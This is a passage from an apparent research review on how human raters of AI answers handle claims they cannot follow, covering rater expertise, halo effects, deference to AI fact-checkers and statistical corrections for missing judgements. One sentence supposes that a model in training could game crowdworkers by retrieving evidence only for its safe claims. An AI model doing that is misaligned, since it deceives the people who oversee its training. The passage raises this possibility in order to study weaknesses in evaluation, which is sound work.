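r × (information in the label) + r(1 − r) × (information in whether the worker responds)

The second part depends on how strongly the response probability is tied to the classifier's parameters. Its factor r(1 − r) is largest when the worker has a 50% chance of responding. It is close to zero when the worker almost always or almost never responds, so a predictable refusal provides almost no information.

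With two categories, knowing that a case is borderline helps the classifier locate the boundary between them. But a refusal doesn't show which side the case is on, because the model assumes that the true category has no effect of its own on refusals.

In the earlier example of 200 pharmacology claims, half were hard, and raters skipped 70 of the hard claims and 10 of the easy ones. Learning that a rater skipped a claim therefore raises the probability that it is hard from 50% to 88%. It also raises the probability that the claim is false from 25% to 36%, but only because 40% of the hard claims and 10% of the easy ones are false. An analyst has to get those two error rates from a source other than the record of skipped claims.

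The practical gains in the paper were small. In one simulation, a method that used refusals as information when choosing which cases to ask about reduced the classifier's avoidable error by 23%, or about a hundredth of a percentage point of total error. The other five comparisons with informative refusals were inconclusive. With the real complaints, the method's modest advantage was statistically clear for only one of the ten workers.

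### Gaps that collection rules create

Some judgements are missing because of how a project collects them. In mathematics, for example, researchers have asked people to judge individual steps of a model's solution. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators look for the first step with a significant error, meaning that its reasoning is wrong or that nobody could reach the correct solution without revising it. The steps before it count as correct and the rest as incorrect.

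The same annotation can be compatible with three different scores. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, and the annotator judges only the first four steps, marking three correct and one incorrect. The rated-only score is 3/4 = 0.75, while the score under AutoPRM's rule is 3/10 = 0.30. If each of the last six steps follows properly from the one before, someone who judged every step by itself might give 9/10 = 0.90.

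Under this rule the later judgements are missing at random (MAR), because whether someone judges step 5 depends only on the recorded verdicts on steps 1 to 4. Standard corrections for MAR data estimate a missing judgement from similar cases that someone did judge, but there are none here because no annotator judges a step after an error. The rule makes sense for training a model to find the first mistake, but its labels can't be used to estimate how often steps after that mistake are sound.

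*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced OpenAI's PRM800K, a large early collection of labels for individual steps in model-written maths solutions. It contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but training used only about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers discarded labels collected for quality control and labels from tasks that the labeller couldn't complete. The discarded quarter includes both kinds, so it gives only an upper limit on how much was lost because labellers couldn't finish. The discarded labels remain in the public dataset. If labellers gave up more often on muddled wrong solutions than on clear correct ones, the filtered labels would make the model's solutions look better than they were.

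Replacing human raters with software doesn't remove the problem. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels each step of a proof by translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In one of its examples, a step correctly relies on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the translation refers to the relevant theorem in a form that the Lean library doesn't accept. The check fails, so the sound step gets an error label even though Lean hasn't shown it to be false.

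The system being rated can also influence which claims people check. WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, answered questions using web pages it had found, and crowdworkers used those pages to compare its answers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, note that these workers generally judged factual accuracy by whether the documents supported a statement, which covered only part of an answer. A worker's ability to judge a claim therefore depended partly on what the model had retrieved. A model under training could exploit this by retrieving good evidence for its safe claims and none for its doubtful ones, although Xu and colleagues didn't test whether WebGPT did so.

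In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had annotators assess long reports on computer science written by AI research tools. To measure relevance, annotators ticked a box beside each passage that didn't help to answer the question. An annotator who can't tell whether a passage is relevant will probably leave the box empty. The passage will then be recorded as relevant even though the annotator made no judgement.

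In a follow-up study, 15 researchers checked whether cited sources supported 80 claims. They could skip items outside their expertise but were asked to avoid it where possible, so that the results wouldn't be skewed towards simple claims. This was reasonable, but it means that some verdicts may come from people who didn't follow the claim. Annotators often said that claims from Elicit, one of the tools, confused them. Excluding those claims raised their agreement with an automatic judge on whether a claim had full support from 69% to 75%. However, the higher figure covers only the claims that people found easier to interpret, which is the kind of selection the instructions were meant to prevent.

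### Raters with different expertise

If incomprehension affects ratings, people who know more about a subject should rate answers differently. Some early evidence comes from interviews in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021). Volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, compared paragraph-length answers on subjects from history to biology. They could look things up on Wikipedia and took about two minutes per pair. Afterwards, they said that they were often unfamiliar with the technical topics and found it hard to tell whether an answer was correct, especially when a long answer was only partly right.

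These volunteers still had clear preferences. In one comparison they chose a human-written answer over the model's 68% of the time, chose the model's 14% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They explained that both answers were often fluent but that one eventually went off topic. A reader can notice this without knowing whether any claim is true. Their choices were probably right in most cases, but they might have been much less reliable if both answers had stayed on topic.

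Xu and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers then compared 50 of the specialists' written justifications with 50 from the WebGPT crowdworkers. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, against 20 for the crowdworkers, and treated completeness as decisive 12 times, against 6. The crowdworkers were more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier for a layperson to judge. One specialist rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break clots up, an error a lay rater could easily have missed.

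However, the two groups judged different questions and answers from different models, which weakens the comparison. The specialists' justifications were also about three times as long on average, partly because the crowdworkers' were optional, and longer justifications can mention more. Ease of understanding was the most common decisive factor in both groups, so the specialists evidently rewarded clear writing too, which was probably right because the answers were meant for non-experts.

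Hwang and colleagues varied expertise more deliberately, although they had only five annotators. In the "near-expert" condition, four of them each chose five questions in or near their own field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. The researchers then compared the annotators' judgements with those of an automatic judge, a Google language model:

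| Agreement with the automatic judge | Near-experts (60 comparisons) | Deep experts (75 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of expected content | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Claims supported by citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall score | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Deep experts agreed with the automatic judge more often on relevance, which Hwang and colleagues call the strongest effect of expertise. But the gap of 11 points is only about 1.3 standard errors, and that calculation treats every comparison as independent, although each question supplied three. On the overall score, deep experts agreed with the judge less often. The conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI tools differed. These figures therefore can't show that deeper knowledge makes ratings more accurate. Agreement with the judge also isn't the same as accuracy, because the judge may be wrong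 about details that only a deep expert would catch.

A second exercise better shows how firmly people hold their judgements. The researchers took the ten reports from each condition where annotators and the automatic judge had disagreed most. They showed the annotators 151 disagreements about relevance, with the judge's reasoning where available. Annotators could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. In both conditions, they kept their own answer around 15% to 17% of the time. But near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective.

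The near-experts may have been persuaded by good arguments. Some of their original judgements may also have been close to guesses, which would explain why they changed their minds so readily. The original dataset would not show this. The statistical test probably overstates how certain the difference is, because it treats the 151 disagreements as independent even though they involved only five people.

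### Answers without an opinion behind them

Another way to look for empty judgements is to check whether raters contradict themselves. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that 19 raters took part in both phases of a chatbot safety study. Eleven of them disagreed with their own earlier ratings at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, both on a scale of about 100 points. When the researchers compared pairs of similar items scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

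Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 contradictions in PRISM, all involving identical prompts and replies, by likely cause. They attributed 57% to "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion to report, and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. These are percentages of the contradictions, not of all ratings. They sorted mainly by the content of each exchange. For example, they counted a contradiction over a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives someone little to have an opinion about.

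None of these categories covers raters who didn't understand what they were rating, although that could explain some of the contradictions. In the most extreme case from PluriHarms, one person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The requests meant much the same thing but used different technical terms, and the person scored one 100 for harm and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as an opinion shaped by the wording. Someone who didn't know the technical terms could have given the same scores, and the dataset doesn't record whether this person knew them.

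The contradictions in PluriHarms matter more because they didn't cancel out on average. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm scores averaging 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. With the small groups of raters typical of preference data, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but if the two halves gave equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points.

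Part of this pattern may also have a mechanical cause. A rater who scores nearly every request close to 100 will have a high average and little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour people with extreme views as well as people with firm ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

Their data on annotators' demographics, ideology, psychology and behaviour explained almost none of the differences in consistency. If the same holds for comprehension, recording raters' general background won't be enough to make their missing judgements missing at random (MAR). A developer would need to know which particular claims each person followed. The analogy is loose, because harm ratings are partly about values, while a medical degree clearly helps someone understand pharmacology.

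### Recovering the missing judgements

Researchers outside AI have sometimes collected the values that would normally be missing. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), Marlin and colleagues compared the ratings listeners gave songs they chose themselves with their ratings of randomly assigned songs. The random songs received much lower ratings. People had mostly been choosing music they expected to like, so the ratings they volunteered poorly predicted what they would think of other songs.

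Wang, Wainer and Thissen (1995) studied exams that let students choose which questions to answer. Normally nobody learns how a student would have done on the question they avoided, so they had students state which question they would choose and then answer the others as well.

The work discussed here includes no comparable study of people who rate AI answers. Such a study would be somewhat more complicated, because when a rater skips a claim, researchers don't learn the rater's verdict or whether the claim is true. They could get the verdict by requiring one, as with the exam questions. That would be enough for songs, since listeners are the authority on what they like, but a layperson's forced guess about a pharmacology claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

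A suitable study could begin by splitting technical answers into claims and having specialists establish which are true, without seeing the raters' responses. Lay raters would first say whether they understood each claim well enough to judge it, and then judge the ones they understood. They would also have to judge a random half of the claims they had skipped, because if they chose which to judge, they would probably pick the easiest ones. Finally, they would say which of two whole answers they preferred.

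The specialists' verdicts would show directly whether skipped claims are false more often than understood ones, and whether the difference holds among claims of similar difficulty. The forced verdicts would show whether raters do better than chance on claims they say they can't judge. If they do, discarding those claims wastes information. If they instead call nearly all of them true, they may also be trusting claims they can't judge when they choose between whole answers.

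Such a study needn't be large. If 90% of understood claims were true but only 80% of skipped ones, about 200 claims of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice the study would need more, because claims from the same answer tend to be true or false together. The work would also be slow, since Xu and colleagues' specialists needed at least 15 minutes for a single pair of answers.

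## Experiments on how people rate what they cannot follow

Researchers can test whether a rater ignored the obscure claims or guessed about them by changing the obscure part of a text and seeing whether the rating changes. A choice between two whole answers doesn't show which the rater did.

Suppose a rater scores an answer by the share of its claims that seem true. The rater understands k claims and thinks u of them are true. Now add m claims that the rater can't follow, and let f be the credit the rater gives each of them. The score changes by

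m / (k + m) × (f − u / k)

Suppose a rater understands 8 claims in a response and 6 of them seem true, for a score of 0.75. Adding 2 claims the rater can't follow raises the score to 0.80 if they get full credit and lowers it to 0.70 if they get half credit. The score stays at 0.75 if the rater ignores the new claims (omission) or assumes they are as good as the rest (a halo effect), which amounts to giving each one 0.75 credit. A change in the score therefore rules out pure omission, but an unchanged score could result from either omission or a halo effect.

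### A meaningless equation and needlessly long words

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested how people rate research when its abstract includes math that nobody could understand. Two hundred American adults with postgraduate degrees rated the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. For each participant, one of the two, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

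The rating advantage is the score of the abstract with the equation minus the score of the other one:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The humanities and education graduates gave credit for a sentence that had no meaning in its context, so omission can't explain their results. The overall effect is modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson concludes that the bias was absent among medical graduates, but the study had only 16 of them, so the true effect in that group could be anywhere from about −5 to 11 points.

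Eriksson didn't ask participants whether they understood the equation or thought it was correct. Participants may have reasoned that researchers who build mathematical models tend to be careful, which could be true on average. Eriksson also points out that scientists may differ from other graduates in something besides mathematical training. He cites a similar finding from a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

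Obscure wording can also lower a rating. In Oppenheimer (2006), *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, 71 Stanford students each read an excerpt from a graduate school application essay, decided whether to admit the writer and said how confident they were. Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67. When Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, the average fell to −2.1. Replacing only every third eligible word gave an average of −0.17.

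Mechanical substitution might itself have made the essays worse, so Oppenheimer also tested replacing long words with shorter synonyms. Another 85 students read part of a sociology dissertation abstract, in either its original or simplified form. They rated the author's intelligence at 4.26 out of 7 for the original and 4.80 for the simplified version.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Oppenheimer reports the difference between the three essay versions as significant at the 5% level, but the published test statistic (F = 2.46) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The trend from simple to complex is significant at that level, and the dissertation result is almost exactly at the threshold.

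The two papers suggest that f can be higher or lower than the credit a reader gives the rest of a text. Eriksson's readers, who were judging the research, saw one opaque sentence at the end of a readable abstract and could skim past it with an impression of sophistication. Oppenheimer's readers, who were judging the writer, had to work through difficult wording from start to finish. In another of Oppenheimer's experiments, readers who had an obvious but irrelevant reason for their difficulty overcorrected for it, which reversed the bias. Pharmacology that a rater cannot check might therefore help an answer if it reads smoothly and harm it if it is laborious to read.

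### Assured wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

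The low weight makes it look as if raters ignored factual errors, but it could also come from inconsistent error marks. The estimate compares one group's overall scores with another group's error marks, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Inconsistent marks push an estimated weight towards zero even if the people giving overall scores care a great deal about facts.

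A quality check in the same study gives better evidence of a halo effect. The researchers sometimes showed annotators a response that the model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told annotators to judge accuracy in absolute terms. Annotators still marked these responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of a response and let it guide their other judgements. Some annotators may also have used "factually incorrect" loosely, to mean that the response didn't correctly answer the prompt.

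The researchers then varied the style of 1,500 responses by giving the models hidden instructions, for example to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Since the instructions could change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones.

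The researchers found fewer factual errors in responses with a cautious tone than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. The crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed when responses used more complex, technical language, although the researchers found fewer factual errors in those responses.

The crowdworkers could only answer yes or no when asked whether a response was factually incorrect. Someone who couldn't tell would probably answer no, which may explain part of the undercount, but not why it grew with assertiveness. The experiment therefore shows that tone influences judgements of fact, but not whether this happens mainly with claims people can't follow or with claims they could have checked but didn't. The researchers knew what they were testing when they made the reference judgements, and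 they acknowledge that these judgements weren't strictly unbiased. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly with current models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### Medical answers that everyone could read

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) compared lay ratings with physicians' assessments. The researchers had a language model answer 150 questions from a telemedicine site. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and their grades put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The low-accuracy group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, since three grades of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer there. The experiments used 30 AI answers from each group and 30 answers from doctors on the site.

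In one experiment, 98 people rated how well they understood ten answers, each written by a doctor or an AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.53 for accurate AI answers, 4.56 for inaccurate ones and 4.32 for doctors' answers. They were right about half the time when guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. A separate group rated the answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. They preferred the accurate AI answers to the doctors', and rated the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

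These readers thought they understood the inaccurate answers. In one exchange, someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The AI answered that it might but that this wasn't guaranteed, while the doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. A layperson can easily follow both answers without being able to tell which is right. If a researcher recorded R by asking "Did you understand this?", nearly all such claims would count as understood. It would be better to ask whether the reader could have noticed if the claim were wrong.

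The design can't show whether people left out the parts they couldn't follow or filled them in, because each person rated whole answers and the researchers didn't alter particular claims. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score, so none of these readily explains the preference for AI answers. In a third experiment, participants trusted the same accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them, so the supposed source must have increased their trust.

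Reputation can influence ratings even when people understand everything. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people used one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who had read the deflated one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of people's work depended on the real model and not on the description. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of their work didn't.

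The tasks included writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms, which require no specialist knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about how people rate obscure claims. Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, but a rater who isn't told which model wrote an answer sees no description that could influence the rating. The answer's style could still suggest which model wrote it.

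### Explaining a choice that someone else made

Some projects ask raters to justify their choices, partly to make sure they have thought about them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if they were asked to justify a response they had rejected. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI responses, then explained each choice on a new page that normally showed the response they had selected. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page showed the rejected response and said they had chosen it.

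Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none. One participant chose a response linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the response they had rejected, which stated that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Psychologists call this choice blindness. Participants could no longer see the two responses side by side and may have forgotten which was which, so the result doesn't show that their original choice was arbitrary. Some wrote justifications that matched the response they had actually chosen, without reporting anything wrong. Others gave reasons vague enough to fit either response. The swaps also replaced whole responses, and Wu didn't record which claims people understood, so the experiment can't show how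 they treated claims they couldn't follow.

It shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence of understanding. This limits what anyone can learn from the justifications in *HelpSteer3-Preference* or from those that Xu and colleagues compared.

### Aids that inform and aids that persuade

If raters guess about the parts of a response they don't understand, a developer could give them help with those parts, but they may defer to the help too. An aid can raise average accuracy just by making people more likely to agree with an AI that is usually right, so experimenters need to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

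*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It runs 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence is the share of usable runs that agree with the majority. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters.

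The researchers then tested which parts of the checker's output would help people. They gave 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or less to ten separate groups, averaging 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the output, and one saw a "debate" in which the AI argued for both verdicts. The main analysis covers the 280 hardest sentences for the checker. Some of the results, compared with unaided raters, were:

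| What raters saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Lower |
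| All of these and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the checker's reasoning along with its verdicts helped most when the checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, because raters were deferring to it. Showing only quotations helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This was the only aid that significantly raised accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. But nine aids were tested, and if none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a nearly one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong (p = 0.023).

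Raters could also choose "Can't confidently assess", although the instructions asked them to avoid it, and the analysis counted this as a wrong answer. An aid could therefore improve the score by making people more willing to guess. If 8% of ratings moved from that option to coin-flip guesses, accuracy would rise by 4 percentage points without anyone understanding more. Jain and colleagues recorded when raters felt unable to judge, and reporting this separately would have shown whether the quotations helped people assess more.

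The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individuals working without help had improved to 82.7% accuracy on the full set. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hardest sentences, and the complete output made people less accurate. This complicates the paper's main result, in which people judged the low-confidence sentences and the checker judged the rest. That method reached 89.3% accuracy with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. But people from earlier rounds could take part again in the aided round, and practised raters without any aid later reached 90.3%, so practice may account for half or more of the two-point gain.

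*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, reports a similar trade-off in diagnosis. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations raise average accuracy only when the model is right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis.

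In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people with little relevant knowledge to judge an AI's answers to questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew the AI was right most of the time. It was right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed with it would score 75%.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions alone, talked to a chatbot about each one and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still lower than the chatbot's. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation, which made them defer less to the chatbot. Someone in this group who began with 50% confidence in the chatbot's answer would typically have moved to about 74%, compared with 83% for someone who hadn't read the arguments. When the chatbot was wrong, those who had read the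 arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Across all questions, the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. All saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The guided group scored 73% and the others 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so the study tested mediocre guidance. Ten people who had no AI help averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study.

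Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim leading to the conclusion may have made people more confident in the conclusion itself. For example, a wrong Lojban translation might come with several correct definitions that are easy to confirm in a dictionary. If someone checked those and then trusted the final step, the claims they understood would have created a halo effect around the one they didn't. The study recorded confidence only in the final answer, so it can't confirm this explanation. Another possibility is that participants researched the right claim and misread what they found.

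### An experiment to separate omission from filling in

The study proposed earlier, with specialists' verdicts and raters' reports on each claim, would become a direct test if researchers also varied the obscure claims at random. For example, they could write versions of the answer about blood-pressure tablets that differ in only a few respects. They could reverse an obscure claim about the pharmacology, so that one drug slows the clearance of the other instead of speeding it up. They could also state the pharmacology confidently or hesitantly, and put an obvious mistake in the plain advice.

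In this experiment, each rater would choose between whole answers first, because questions about individual claims might change their choice. With the answers still visible, they would then say whether they could have told if each claim was false, and guess whether it was even if they couldn't tell. Existing labels don't quite capture whether a rater could judge a claim. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines whether people's judgements of whole summaries match errors in individual sentences. For that paper, an annotator labelled 492 sentences as faithful, unfaithful or "unclear/fragment", but the last label could mean either that a sentence was badly written or that the annotator couldn't follow it.

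If the raters really can't judge the pharmacology, the different ways of handling it predict different results:

| Change to the answer | Rater ignores obscure claims | Rater judges them by their tone | Rater judges them by the plain advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse obscure claims | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| State them hesitantly | No effect | Overall rating falls | No effect |
| Put a mistake in the plain advice | Overall rating falls, guesses about obscure claims don't change | Overall rating falls, guesses about obscure claims don't change | Overall rating and guesses about obscure claims both fall |

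If ratings fall when the obscure claims are reversed to make them false, raters understood more than they reported. Raters' guesses about individual claims distinguish those who ignore obscure claims from those who give them the same credit as the rest. But a guess shows only what raters believe when asked, and they may not have considered it when choosing an answer. Adding more obscure claims would help, because a rater who assumes they are correct should prefer the longer version of an answer with some visible mistakes.

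The experiment would be affordable if raters scored answers in pairs, one altered and one unaltered. About 80 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 6.6 points among Eriksson's humanities and social science graduates, assuming the same variation between people. Detecting an effect half that size with the same probability would take about 320 raters.

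## Selection models, imputation and follow-up samples

An analyst who knows which claims a rater skipped can try to correct the rated-only score. There are several statistical methods for this, each relying on an assumption about the skipped claims or on extra evidence about them. All of them need a record of R for each claim, which preference datasets seldom contain, so most tests of these methods come from simulations or neighbouring fields.

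### Weighting and filling in

In the earlier example of 200 pharmacology claims, the rated-only score was 0.825, while the true share was 0.75. Raters understood 90 of the 100 easy claims, of which 81 were true, and 30 of the 100 hard claims, of which 18 were true. If the dataset records difficulty, an analyst can recover 0.75 in three ways.

Inverse probability weighting uses each rated claim to represent similar unrated claims as well. If raters understand a share π of one kind of claim, each rated claim of that kind counts 1/π times. Here π is 0.9 for easy claims and 0.3 for hard ones, and raters marked 81 easy claims and 18 hard ones as true, so the estimate is 81/0.9 + 18/0.3 = 150 true claims out of 200.

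Imputation keeps the raters' verdicts and predicts the missing ones. Among rated claims, 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones are true. The analyst therefore counts 9 of the 10 unrated easy claims and 42 of the 70 unrated hard ones as true. Adding the 99 claims that raters found true gives 150 again.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two. Write μ for the predicted chance that a claim is true. The estimate is the average, over all claims, of

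μ + R × (T − μ) / π

Every claim contributes its prediction to the estimate, and a rated claim also contributes the difference between its rating and its prediction, scaled up to cover the unrated claims like it. The result is right if either the predictions, μ, or the probabilities of being rated, π, are right. If the analyst knows π but wrongly predicts 0.825 for every claim, the predictions add up to 165 true claims. The corrections add 7.5 true claims among the easy ones and remove 22.5 among the hard ones, which leaves 150. With the right μ and the wrong π, the differences cancel within each level of difficulty and the total is still 150. If nobody recorded difficulty, both μ and π are wrong and the estimated share of true claims goes back to 0.825.

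All three methods therefore need judgements to be missing at random (MAR), which is not the case for answer A.

They also need overlap, meaning every kind of claim has some chance of getting a verdict. If no rater can follow derivations of how fast the body clears a drug, there are no verdicts on them to weight, and any prediction about them has to come from other kinds of claims. If raters understand 2% of the derivations, each verdict counts 50 times, and one mistaken verdict can shift the whole estimate.

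*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) examines similar conditions for preference data. In one example, medical experts and untrained users write their own prompts and rate the replies. Experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon and tend to like the detail. An analyst who doesn't know which users are experts could conclude that people in general like jargon. Knowing which users are experts helps only if both groups rate every kind of reply, but untrained users may seldom see replies with jargon.

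Overlap can't hold literally for text, because nearly every reply is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition, that every combination of the features that matter to users occurs somewhere in the data. Ratings of claims might not meet even this condition. If every claim about drug clearance uses vocabulary that lay raters don't know, we can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the vocabulary, however much data we collect.

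Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, tested doubly robust estimation on human ratings of conversations. They used quality, creativity, humour and toxicity scores from OpenAssistant, a public dataset with 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations. They hid some scores based on each message's content, its language and whether a person or the assistant wrote it. Averages of the remaining scores were biased, and their confidence intervals excluded the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the true averages.

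Because the rule used only recorded features, the scores were missing at random (MAR) by construction. The test shows that the correction works when its main assumption holds, but not whether that assumption holds when raters choose what to skip.

The study also shows why an analyst should not treat ratings from the same conversation as independent. For humour, an interval calculated under that assumption was too narrow and missed the true average, while an interval that allowed for the dependence included it. In the extreme case, where the claims in an answer are either all true or all false, 100 claims provide no more information than one.

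Zeng and colleagues extend the method to missing data that depend on what came earlier in a conversation. The analyst condenses that earlier part into a short summary. This could work for a rater who gives up at the third step of an explanation, as long as the summary captures why they gave up.

### Gaps that the researcher chooses

The chance of getting a verdict, π, is hard to estimate when raters decide what to skip, but a researcher who picks the items for human review at random knows it exactly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses this in a two-stage design, in which a language model scores every item, people rate a random subset, and a doubly robust estimator combines the two. Because π is known, the estimate is valid even if the model is a poor judge, and a better judge only reduces the number of human ratings needed.

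Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. Let N be the number of items that the judge scores, π the share that people also rate, and ρ the correlation between the human ratings and the predictions made from the judge's scores. The design reaches the same precision when

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − ρ²) × (1 − π)/π]

For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.70, a judge that scores 2,000 items reduces the human ratings needed from 200 to 65. Scoring more items helps less and less, because the number of human ratings needed can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

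Researchers can also have people rate more of the items that the judge predicts poorly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge scores 500 items of a kind it predicts well (ρ² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (ρ² = 0.3). Matching the precision of 200 human ratings then takes as few as 94, with 33 from the first kind and 61 from the second. By the same formula, sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small.

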